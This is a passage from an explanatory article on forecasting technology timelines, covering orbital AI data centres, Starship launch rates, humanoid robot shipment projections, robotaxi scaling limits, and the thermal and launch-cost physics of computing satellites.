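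| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | The chip alone draws 350–700 watts at full load, depending on the version |
| Google's Suncatcher prototype | October 2026 | Four TPUs, Google's own AI chips | Probably about 1 kilowatt for the chips, if they draw as much as on the ground |

Starcloud used its satellite for the first AI training run in orbit, according to *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026). The model was tiny, and the run demonstrated that the chip could do the work. Starcloud hopes to eventually have 88,000 more satellites with a total of 20 gigawatts of computing, or about 227 kilowatts each, which is more than 300 times what a single H100 draws.

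The Chinese constellation has twelve satellites, and its builders, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab, eventually want 2,800. The total speed they have given for the twelve is about what two or three H100s can reach on simple arithmetic. They built the constellation mainly to process data that satellites collect, so it is closer to the picture-sorting satellites than to a data centre for users on Earth. A question about "the first orbital data centre" could resolve differently depending on whether it counts computing for other satellites.

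Google built its prototype with the imaging company Planet, according to *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026), published on the day of the launch. The mission will test how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). A rocket shakes its cargo for about ten minutes and can subject it to ten times the force of gravity. Four weeks after launch, Google received what Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called the first AI response from "a data center class TPU in orbit". Starcloud had already run AI models in orbit on another company's chip, so the claim to be first applies only to this type of chip.

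None of these craft meets the definition of deployment for an orbital data centre, because none has serving regular customers on Earth as its main job. They show that modern AI chips can start up and run in orbit. It is still unknown how long the chips last, what the computing costs and whether anyone will pay for it.

### What companies have only announced

SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. It calls the system Starmind and its first satellite design AI1. According to Kenney (2026), in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, each AI1 would supply 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, and would carry computing equivalent to one Nvidia GB300 rack. Kenney calls AI1 "the first-ever orbital data center", although none has flown.

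In September, SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company aimed to launch the first Starmind satellites in 2027 (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). SpaceX also wants 5 to 10 gigawatts of computing on the ground by 2027. Putting 5 gigawatts in orbit would take about 42,000 AI1 satellites, nearly four times as many as the Starlink network has now.

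| Plan | Date first given | Date given most recently |
|---|---|---|
| First SpaceX-Nvidia computing system in orbit | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2027 |
| AI1 mass production | End of 2027 at the earliest | No change |
| Starcloud-2 | October 2026 | 2027 |
| Two Google Suncatcher prototypes | Early 2027 | First launched in October 2026; second still to come |

The launch date for SpaceX's system has not changed so far. In August, ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026) reported a date in the fourth quarter of 2027, with plans to scale up in 2028. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced the hardware, Kyber Galaxy, which it is designing with SpaceX. It fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of their usual space. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*, still gave 2027 for the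 launch. This is only weak evidence that the project is on schedule, because just three months separate the two announcements and most of the work that could cause a delay lies ahead.

Starcloud-2 has already slipped by at least two months and possibly by more than a year, since "2027" could mean January or December. Starcloud plans to mass-produce a later model, Starcloud-3, with 200 kilowatts of power. Deutscher notes that the company reportedly relies on SpaceX for launches, even though SpaceX's AI1 would compete with Starcloud-3. A forecaster should allow for the chance that SpaceX gives its own satellites priority if rockets are scarce.

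Three dated promises in this field have now come due or been met early. Starcloud, then called Lumen Orbit, planned to launch its first satellite in May 2025 and launched it six months late. It missed its October 2026 target for the second. Google launched its first prototype a few months early. One success in three is too little data to establish a success rate, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 90%. Each promise was also to launch one small craft, so the results are very weak evidence of whether a company can launch thousands.

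### Starship

The big plans for orbital computing depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, whose two stages are meant to return and fly again. In NVIDIA's announcement, Elon Musk said full reuse of Starship would make it possible to launch Starmind satellites at huge scale. Promises about Starship are therefore a more useful guide to the scale of orbital computing than the few promises about the computers.

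Starship's schedule matters less for launching the first AI1 than for launching the thousandth, because a single satellite may not need Starship. Kenney gives the design's output as 70 kilowatts per ton, so a satellite with a peak of 150 kilowatts would weigh a little over two tons. SpaceX's older Falcon 9 can lift several times that, although a folded AI1 might be too bulky for it.

On 28 September 2019, Musk said SpaceX wanted to try to reach orbit with Starship in less than six months. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Starship still hadn't reached orbit. It did so on 28 September 2026, exactly seven years after Musk's remark. Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* that one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early and controllers debated for a few minutes whether to continue. They went ahead, and the ship released 26 Starlink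 satellites.

On a literal reading, that makes Musk about six and a half years late. A more lenient scorer could say four years, because Starship came close to orbital speed in March 2024 and SpaceX then chose to keep it just short of orbit so that a failed ship would fall back to Earth by itself. SpaceX did the same in its July 2026 tests. Starship released working Starlink satellites during those tests, but they burned up in the atmosphere because the ship hadn't reached orbit, according to Boyle.

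The next flight, on 13 November, also reached orbit. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported that SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages with the launch tower's mechanical arms, but the booster had to come down in the Gulf of Mexico. Smith's *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit* (2026) said that SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reported that SpaceX caught the upper stage for the first time on 14 November. This was a major step, but SpaceX still has to show that it can refly a caught ship quickly and cheaply.

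SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, made the best-known forecast of how often Starship would fly. In November 2024, just after the company passed 400 Falcon launches, she said she would not be surprised by 400 Starship flights in the next four years. Starship has flown ten times since then. To reach 400 by mid-November 2028, it would have to fly 390 more times in a little over 23 months, or once every 44 hours.

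Starship flights are becoming more frequent. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28*, reports that Flight 12 came on 22 May 2026, after a seven-month gap, and that Flight 14 was delayed by six days. Flight 13 followed on 24 July (Boyle (2026), *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). The gaps between flights then fell from 66 days to 46. Flight 16 is due on 16 December at the earliest, which would cut the gap to 33 days, the shortest yet (Lausson (2026), *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*). If SpaceX then kept flying every 33 days, it would have made just over 30 flights by the end of Shotwell's four years. Even one flight a week from now on would bring the total to only about 110.

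Shotwell will almost certainly be wrong if her remark meant that 400 flights were likely. But people say they "would not be surprised" by events they give a one-in-five chance, and the Brier score penalises a 20% forecast only slightly if the event doesn't happen. The remark caused more trouble for people who repeated it as a plan. An investor who assumed 100 Starship flights a year when modelling an orbital data centre would have overestimated the number of flights by a factor of about 20 in each of the first two years.

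Other dates for Starship have slipped by years. In 2017 Musk wanted to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but none has left for Mars. The Japanese businessman Yusaku Maezawa booked a trip around the Moon for 2023 and cancelled it in 2024. When NASA chose Starship in 2021 to land astronauts on the Moon, it was aiming for 2024. Boyle now gives early 2028 as the possible date. In September 2026, Musk said that Starship was "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights". That would mean 8,760 flights a year, compared with four in the first eleven months of 2026.

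Sceptics have also been wrong about SpaceX. In 2013, Richard Bowles of the European launch company Arianespace called reusable rockets a dream, but SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. Bowles was right that launches wouldn't soon cost $5 million or $15 million, since SpaceX still charges outside customers several times that. Brooks admits he didn't foresee how often Falcon 9 would fly, although he found that his cautious predictions about SpaceX's newer plans had been too optimistic.

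### Older records that can stand in

Orbital computing has almost no track record, so a forecaster has to use the record of something else. New rockets are the natural reference class for a plan that needs a rocket nobody has flown. The table compares the first launch date that developers gave for each of seven large rockets with the date it first flew. Where they gave only a year, the delay runs from the end of that year.

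| Rocket | Announced | First flight planned | First flight | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | 2005 | Mid-2007 | June 2010 | 3 years |
| NASA's Space Launch System | 2010 | End of 2016 | November 2022 | 6 years |
| Falcon Heavy | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 | 4 years |
| Japan's H3 | 2014 | By March 2021 | March 2023 (failed) | 2 years |
| Ariane 6 | 2014 | 2020 | July 2024 | 3½ years |
| Vulcan | 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | 4 years |
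| New Glenn | 2016 | 2020 | January 2025 | 4 years |

All seven rockets in the table flew late, with a median delay of four years. The typical rocket took almost twice as long from announcement to first flight as its developer had planned. The full record is worse, because the table leaves out rockets that companies announced but never flew.

Starship has already flown, so the more useful question for orbital computing is how quickly new rockets go from first flight to frequent flights. Falcon 9 made only 13 flights in its first five calendar years, 2010 to 2014. Vulcan flew twice in 2024 and once in 2025. Its operator, United Launch Alliance, had hoped for about 20 launches in 2025 across Vulcan and an older rocket, but managed six. Starship's four flights in 2026 fit this pattern, though SpaceX has more money and experience of frequent launches than its rivals had.

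Satellite constellations are the better reference class for plans to build and launch thousands of similar craft. Their record is more mixed:

- Teledesic planned 840 internet satellites in 1994, with service in 2001. It launched one test satellite and gave up in 2002.
- Iridium planned to start replacing its telephone satellites in 2015 and started in January 2017.
- OneWeb promised global internet service in 2019. It went bankrupt in 2020, found new owners and had enough satellites in orbit for global coverage in March 2023.
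- Amazon's licence required it to have half of its 3,236 satellites in orbit by July 2026. In January it asked for two more years.
- China's Qianfan network aimed for 648 satellites by the end of 2025 and had launched little more than 100.
- Musk said in January 2015 that Starlink would begin service in about five years. It opened to test customers in October 2020.

Starlink was less than a year late, while the other projects that got going were about two to four years late or fell far short of their planned numbers. It is the closest match to Starmind, since SpaceX makes both the satellites and the rocket in each case. But Starlink began launching on Falcon 9, which had flown 20 times in the year before the first large batch went up. Starlink also sold internet access to people in remote places who could not easily get it otherwise, whereas Starmind would compete with data centres on the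 ground.

These classes imply different launch dates for the first AI1 satellite. SpaceX showed the design in June 2026 and aims to launch it in late 2027, about 18 months later. If the satellite takes twice as long as planned, as the typical new rocket did, it will reach orbit in mid-2029. If SpaceX does as well as it did with Starlink, the delay will be under a year and it will fly in 2028. The second half of 2028 is a reasonable middle estimate, but SpaceX has a fair chance of launching on time if it counts a stripped-down test model as the first AI1.

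## Projecting from growth rates and the limits on growth

The delays in older rocket and satellite projects help forecasters judge when something will first happen. To estimate how many robots or launches there will be in a given year, they usually extend recent growth. A small change in the growth rate can alter the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Exponential growth, the S-curve and Wright's law

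A quantity grows exponentially if it rises by the same percentage every year:

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g)^t

Here N₀ is the starting number, g is the yearly growth rate and t is the number of years. Waymo gave about 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Three more years of 50% growth would bring the monthly figure to 1.53 × 1.5³, or 5.2 million. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), or 1.7 years at that rate.

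Nothing grows like this for ever, because buyers, sites or materials run out. The logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, includes a ceiling:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is when the quantity reaches half of K. Suppose K is a million robots a year, r is 1 and t₀ is 2030. Shipments are then 18,000 in 2026 and 47,000 in 2027, a rise of 164%. They reach 500,000 in 2030 and 731,000 in 2031, a rise of only 46%. In the early years the curve is almost exactly exponential, so the ceiling hardly affects the data a forecaster has at that point.

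Wright's law concerns cost. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general form:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

C(x) is the cost of the xth unit, and each doubling of x cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). Suppose a humanoid costs $20,000 to build when the world has made 100,000 of them, and each doubling cuts the cost by 15%. After four doublings, at 1.6 million robots, it costs 20,000 × 0.85⁴, or about $10,400. That takes four years if the total number made doubles every year, but twelve if it doubles every three years.

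A forecast that uses Wright's law can easily become circular. The forecaster assumes that robots will sell in the millions because they will be cheap, and that they will be cheap because makers will have sold millions. To avoid this, the forecaster has to ask who would buy robots at the higher prices charged before then.

Falling prices also don't prove that costs are following the law, because the product may have changed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) mentions a humanoid called Bumi priced at under $1,600, but its maker designed it for conversation and movement, not work. Cheap models can also make unit sales grow much faster than revenue. Unitree shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its revenue for the first nine months, which includes four-legged robots, rose only 56%, according to Global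 Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### How fast Falcon 9 grew

Brooks counts 46 Falcon 9 launches in the rocket's first eight years and 582 in total after sixteen. He calls this 38% growth a year, sustained for eight years, and considers that very high for any complex technology. His counts give (582 ÷ 46)^(1/8) = 1.37, or 37% a year. Including 11 flights of Falcon Heavy, which joins three Falcon 9 boosters, gives 38%.

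But this is the growth of the total number of launches since 2010. Estimating how many satellites SpaceX can launch next year requires the number of launches per year. The table includes Falcon Heavy.

| Year | Launches | Change in launches | Running total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 18 | – | 46 | – |
| 2018 | 21 | +17% | 67 | 46% |
| 2019 | 13 | −38% | 80 | 19% |
| 2020 | 26 | +100% | 106 | 33% |
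| 2021 | 31 | +19% | 137 | 29% |
| 2022 | 61 | +97% | 198 | 45% |
| 2023 | 96 | +57% | 294 | 48% |
| 2024 | 134 | +40% | 428 | 46% |
| 2025 | 165 | +23% | 593 | 39% |
| 2026, to 30 November | 128 | −15% at this pace | 721 | 22% so far |

Launches per year grew by an average of 32% between 2017 and 2025, close to the running total's 38%. But in 2025 launches per year grew by only 23%, while the total grew by 39%. SpaceX is launching less often in 2026, but the total hides this because it can never fall. Even if SpaceX had only matched its 2025 count of 165 launches in 2026, the total would have grown by 28%.

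Even the right measure would have produced a forecast for 2026 that was much too high. Growth of 38% a year in total launches implies about 225 launches in 2026, and growth of 32% in yearly launches implies 218, but SpaceX is heading for about 140. Growth in one product often ends when its maker moves on to the next, and SpaceX may be saving satellites for Starship. If so, the fall in launches reflects a change of rocket rather than a lack of capacity.

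The average also depends heavily on the first year chosen. Starting from 2019, with 13 launches, instead of 2017, with 18, raises it from 32% to 53%. SpaceX's targets for the year ahead were more useful, though usually too high. The company hoped for up to 38 or 39 launches in 2020 and made 26. It aimed for 100 in 2023 and about 144 in 2024, and fell short by less than 10% both times. For 2025 it projected more than 150 launches, raised that a month later to at least 175, and made 165.

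### Humanoid shipments to 2030 and 2040

Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025. In 2026 it counted more than 38,000 shipped in nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter merely equals the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 238% more than in 2025. (The question of whether Counterpoint's count will pass 50,000 now looks very likely to resolve yes, since fewer than 12,000 more robots would be enough.)

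The table projects those 54,000 forward at three rates.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Falcon 9 launches, 2017–2025 | 164,000 | 2.6 million |
| 95% | IDC's forecast of April 2026 | 780,000 | 620 million |
| 238% | 2026 repeated every year | 7.0 million | 1.3 trillion |

The last figure is more than 100 new robots a year for every person alive, so growth has to slow well before then. It may be slowing already. Counterpoint's figures imply roughly 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025, 10,500 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026, doubling about every six months. For the total to double again in the second half of 2026, makers would have to ship about 28,000 in the fourth quarter. But this comparison mixes installations with shipments, and a strong December could show that growth hasn't slowed.

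Even the recent growth rate is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global measured growth of 272% and Counterpoint Research nearly 300%, while 证券时报's *IDC：预计2030年全球人形机器人出货量将超过75万台* reports that IDC measured 432.1%. Over four years, the highest rate gives about four times as many robots as the lowest from the same starting number.

The problem remains if we use an S-curve instead of an exponential, because two years of data aren't enough to locate the ceiling. All four curves below pass exactly through 16,000 in 2025 and 54,000 in 2026.

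| Ceiling, robots a year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 122,000 | 174,000 | 198,000 |
| 2 million | 174,000 | 495,000 | 1.6 million |
| 26 million | 182,000 | 604,000 | 5.6 million |
| None (exponential) | 182,000 | 615,000 | 7.0 million |

Even a perfect count of 2027 shipments would probably rule out only the lowest ceiling. The other three curves would still be within 5% of each other, and research firms' counts for the same six months differ by far more than that. By the time shipments clearly departed from the exponential, much of the period a forecaster cared about would be over.

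Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than shipment data, such as a count of possible buyers. Laboratories, rental firms, factories and households each have their own ceiling and may start buying at different times. Total shipments could flatten once laboratories and theme parks have enough robots, then rise again if factories find them worth buying.

Published forecasts for 2030 mostly assume growth between the first two rates in the table. According to TechRepublic, Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to rise from nearly 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, which requires growth of 70% a year. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, up 73% a year from its figure of 50,000 for 2026, in a forecast carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC's figure of more than 750,000 requires growth of about 93% a year from Counterpoint's likely total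 for 2026. Each of these rates is more than twice the growth rate of Falcon 9 launches, although a robot is much easier to copy than a rocket launch.

Earlier forecasts of humanoid robot shipments were far too low. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030, but Counterpoint's count passed that level in the first nine months of 2026. Omdia later estimated that shipments had passed 10,000 in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast 1,000 shipments in 2025 and 182,000 in 2030.

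Omdia's starting point was a bigger problem than its growth rate. Its forecast for 2030 assumed growth of 83% a year from 2024, which implies only about 1,000 robots in 2024. Applying the same growth rate to the 13,000 robots it later estimated for 2025 gives about 267,000 in 2030, seven times the original forecast. When a market is this small, updating the starting figure every year can matter more than refining the growth rate.

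A forecast can also be right about how many robots are installed but wrong about where they are used. In January 2026, Counterpoint Research expected more than 100,000 humanoids to have been installed by 2027, with 72% of that year's installations in logistics, manufacturing and car-making. The total is on course, since two years' robots alone should bring it to about 70,000 by the end of 2026. The 72% share would require a sharp change. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) described a move towards industry, but factories and warehouses still took fewer than one in five robots in the first half of 2026, and shops, theme parks and public spaces accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

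The longest of the recent forecasts comes from the research firm Berg Insight, which expects annual shipments to grow 63.7% a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). At that rate, shipments would grow from 16,000 to only about 16 million in fourteen years and would take fifteen to reach 26 million. The 16,000 is therefore probably a figure for 2025, which is also when Berg's forecast for mobile-network subscriptions in the same announcement begins. If so, the forecast implies about 26,000 shipments in 2026, roughly half of Counterpoint's likely count, though Berg may be counting only larger robots.

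Berg's totals also imply that prices will fall. Berg expects the market to grow from $890 million to $554 billion, so the average robot would cost about $56,000 at the start and $21,000 in 2040. With steady growth, the total number of robots ever built grows by the same factor as yearly shipments, which here is 1,625, or 10.7 doublings. The price would have to fall by about 9% per doubling, a modest assumption given that Wright found more than twice that for labour on aeroplanes. It is much harder to believe that buyers will find 26 million robots a year worth $21,000 each. People already buy robot vacuum cleaners at a similar rate, about 7.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 by IDC's count, but those cost a few hundred dollars and do a job that people know they want done.

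Projections from growth rates alone range from about 160,000 humanoids in 2030 to well over a million. To narrow that range, a forecaster needs to know what might limit production or use.

### Parts and factories

A factory can build only as many robots as its scarcest part allows. If a maker can get motors for 100,000 robots, computers for 80,000 and gears for 30,000, it can build only 30,000, and doubling the supply of motors won't raise output. In April 2025 Musk said that China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were affecting production of Optimus, whose motors use them. Tesla's difficulty making a durable hand could limit output in the same way.

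Removing one bottleneck exposes the next. SpaceX lands and reuses its Falcon boosters, so it no longer has to build a new one for each launch, and used boosters have now made about 650 flights. But SpaceX still discards the upper stage on every Falcon 9 launch, so its 165 launches in 2025 required 165 new upper stages, or one every 53 hours.

A rough count of parts can test a projection. If each humanoid has 30 powered joints, the 780,000 robots in the middle row of the growth table would need 23 million joint drives in 2030. The 542,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2024 needed about 3.3 million, if the typical arm has six joints. Suppliers would therefore have to increase production several times over in four years. That would be very difficult but conceivable, since makers of cars and appliances already buy small motors in far greater numbers.

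Factories also take time to reach full speed. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and quality control were entirely separate challenges. The company had built a little over 5,000 humanoids by January 2026, 15,000 by June and 20,000 by September. That is about 2,000 a month from January to June and about 1,700 a month afterwards. The dates are too imprecise to show that output really fell, but the totals give no sign of it tripling within a year. Company announcements usually give the running total, so a forecaster should work out output per month to avoid repeating the Falcon 9 mistake.

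The same test applies to Tesla's plans. In October Musk said the company might be building 20,000 Optimus robots a week, a year from then at the earliest. Output would have to double every ten weeks to rise from about 500 a week to that level in a year. IDC expected several makers to have the capacity to build tens of thousands of robots a year by 2026, but a maker may lack the parts or customers to use its full capacity.

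### Permits

Without a permit, a robotaxi service can be stuck at zero cars even when its vehicles and staff are ready, and once the permit arrives it can grow by months' worth at once. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that in August 2026 the state's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start in Sacramento and San Diego. Forecasters could not have predicted Waymo's opening in San Diego two months later by fitting a curve to its earlier rides there, because it had not yet given any paid driverless rides in the city.

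Forecasting the permit as a separate event is better. Suppose a city has a 60% chance of approving a service this year, and the operator would run 300 cars if approved. The average outcome is 180 cars, but neither possible outcome is close to 180. A forecaster should report a 40% chance of no cars and a 60% chance of about 300.

Federal rules could restrict cars that have no steering wheel or pedals, because the US government wrote many of its safety standards for vehicles with a human driver. A maker whose car doesn't meet them can apply for an exemption, which has traditionally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla maintains that the Cybercab meets the standards and so needs no exemption, and regulators are examining that claim. Texas had 1,224 Cybercabs registered by 4 December, which is below the exemption limit, so whether Tesla is right has made little difference so far. For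 a forecast of 50,000 in 2028, the limit could matter more than anything about the car or the factory, unless Congress or the regulator raises it first.

### Human support and the San Francisco power cut

Remote staffing seems easy to expand if demand for help stays near its average. With one worker on duty for every 43 cars, a fleet of 4,000 needs about 93 workers at a time, and the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would need about 465. Covering each post day and night takes about five employees, so the larger fleet would need about 2,300. A taxi company with 20,000 cars would need many times more drivers. But demand for help can rise far above the average, as it did during the power cut of 20 December 2025.

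According to Brooks, the power cut began in a small part of San Francisco in the late morning and had spread to large areas by nightfall. As more traffic signals went dark, the cars sent more requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross than the staff could handle.

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long each one took, but a simple model shows how a team that is far too large on most days can be overwhelmed. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road, which is Brooks's guess, and that 25 remote workers each take a minute per request, so the team can answer 1,500 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car requests help about once every 200 miles, the rate in Waymo's California filings, or once every 13 hours at 15 miles per hour. The fleet then sends about 75 requests an hour, which keeps the workers busy 5% of the time.

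Now suppose the signals fail and each car asks for confirmation once every 20 minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour, twice what the team can answer. The queue grows until half the fleet has stopped and the other half sends only 1,500 an hour. Each request then takes 20 minutes to clear. The real result would be worse, because stopped cars block other cars.

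The problem might never appear in a small fleet. Fifty cars with three workers would send 150 requests an hour in the same power cut, and the team could answer 180. A large fleet would also cope if the power failed in only a few streets. If 100 of the 1,000 cars were affected, the fleet would send about 375 requests an hour, including requests at the usual rate from the other 900. This is consistent with Waymo's statement that its procedure had been effective during smaller outages.

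Ordinary requests for help have unrelated causes, such as a parked lorry in one street and a confusing lane marking in another. In a large fleet they average out, so a team that expects 75 an hour will hardly ever receive more than 110. An operator can therefore use fewer workers per car as its fleet grows. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects many cars at once, so the peak in requests grows with the fleet, while the number of spare staff may not. A falling ratio of staff to cars is good evidence of lower costs, but it can also mean that the service is less able to cope when many cars need help at once.

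An operator can keep up with requests for help by adding staff or by making the cars ask less often. In the model, adding staff would mean having 50 workers, who would be idle more than 97% of the time on ordinary days. Waymo changed the software instead, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". Brooks objects that this solves the problem by removing a safety check. Whether he is right depends on how often workers' answers stopped cars from making mistakes, which Waymo hasn't published.

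The failure interrupted Waymo's growth only briefly. The company paused its service in the area, told the cars to park and returned them to their depots in waves. Its weekly rides in California reached a record the following September, so a forecaster who treated the backlog as a permanent ceiling would have been wrong. Cruise's service, however, never recovered from a single crash and the company's handling of it. A projection for a robotaxi fleet should therefore allow for short pauses and a small chance that growth stops altogether.

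The cars need some physical help, and software can't replace all of it. Gig workers close doors, tow-truck drivers collect broken-down cars, and Waymo has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. Brooks asks what would happen in a large earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and gig workers would be looking after themselves. Emergency crews would have little time to move parked robotaxis. He suggests cities might tax operators to pay for more crews, or angry residents might try to shut the services down.

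## Estimating from physical and cost limits: data centres in orbit

No company runs a data centre in orbit yet, so forecasters cannot fit a growth curve. They can instead work out how large and heavy the machine must be, price each part, and find what would have to change for it to beat the alternative on the ground. This usually yields a threshold, such as a launch price. To put a date on it, they must also forecast when the price will fall that far.

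This example uses a satellite that supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts, the planned average for SpaceX's AI1. A large data centre on the ground uses a gigawatt, about as much power as 8,300 of these satellites.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away, so it can leave only as infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate:

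P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 300 kelvin (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, a square metre radiates 413 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square metre of it sheds about 830 watts. The satellite therefore needs 120,000 ÷ 830, or about 145 square metres of panel, a little over half a tennis court.

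A hotter panel can be much smaller. At 350 kelvin (77 °C), 78 square metres would be enough. But the chips have to be hotter than the panel for heat to flow to it, and they slow down at about 84 °C. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40–60 °C.

The panel also absorbs heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) subtracts this absorbed heat from the heat the panel emits. If the panel absorbs 20% as much heat as it emits, its area must be 25% larger, or about 180 square metres. At 40%, the area must be 67% larger, or about 240 square metres.

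SpaceX plans a 110-square-metre radiator that sheds 1,400 watts per square metre and stays edge-on to the Sun, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). That totals 154 kilowatts, just enough for AI1's peak load of 150 kilowatts. By the formula, the panel would have to run at 69 °C to shed that much, which is above Parrack and Moorhouse's limit, and hotter still if it absorbs any heat. At the average load of 120 kilowatts, it would have to run at only 48 °C. The design therefore looks reasonable at average load but tight at peak.

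The radiator's weight is more uncertain than its area. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so at that rate this satellite would need 9 tons of them, more than four times AI1's planned total mass. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that warmer carbon-fibre panels could shed 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to about 700 kilograms. Engineers have tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown radiators this light at this scale. They would also have to keep working after tiny meteoroids and debris punctured them.

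### Collecting the power

Sunlight near the Earth carries 1,361 watts per square metre. SpaceX is designing for 250 watts of electricity per square metre of solar array, so 120 kilowatts would take 480 square metres. The 150-kilowatt array Kenney describes would take 600 square metres at the same output per square metre.

These figures are for an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where the satellite is almost always in sunlight. In an ordinary low orbit, it could spend up to 36 minutes of every 95 in the Earth's shadow, so it would need batteries that deliver 71 kilowatt-hours and a larger solar array to recharge them.

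Other estimates of the array's area differ by more than a factor of two. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, the computer scientist van Berkel (2026) assumes 400 watts per square metre, which gives 300 square metres for this satellite. Turyshev's figures imply about 680 square metres, because they allow for electrical losses, the satellite's own equipment and ageing. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output each year in orbit. If AI1's array starts at 150 kilowatts and loses output at that rate, it will fall below 120 kilowatts before the end of its third year.

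AI1's planned peak of 70 kilowatts per ton works out to 18 kilograms per kilowatt of average power. Turyshev estimates 34–59 kilograms per kilowatt, including 29 for the solar array, batteries and radiator alone. Turyshev based the solar and battery figures on a survey of existing spacecraft hardware, whereas SpaceX has not yet flown AI1. SpaceX may well beat the older hardware, but a forecaster should not treat 18 kilograms per kilowatt as a measured value.

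### Google's launch-price threshold

Google's case for its Suncatcher project is in Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They compare the cost of launching a power supply with the cost of buying electricity on the ground:

Launch cost per kilowatt per year = (kilograms per kilowatt × launch price per kilogram) ÷ years of life

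Their best example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, their figure for Falcon 9, launch costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram it would cost about $810, roughly what American data centres spend on electricity ($570–3,000 per kilowatt per year). With the same $200 price and five-year life, launch would cost $720 per kilowatt per year for AI1's planned mass of 18 kilograms per kilowatt, and $1,600 for 40 kilograms per kilowatt, near the low end of Turyshev's range.

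The $200 threshold covers launch only. The comparison leaves out the costs of building the satellite, of buildings on the ground, and of chips in either place, and the paper states that it is not a full economic analysis. The threshold therefore doesn't measure the price at which orbital computing becomes cheaper than computing on the ground.

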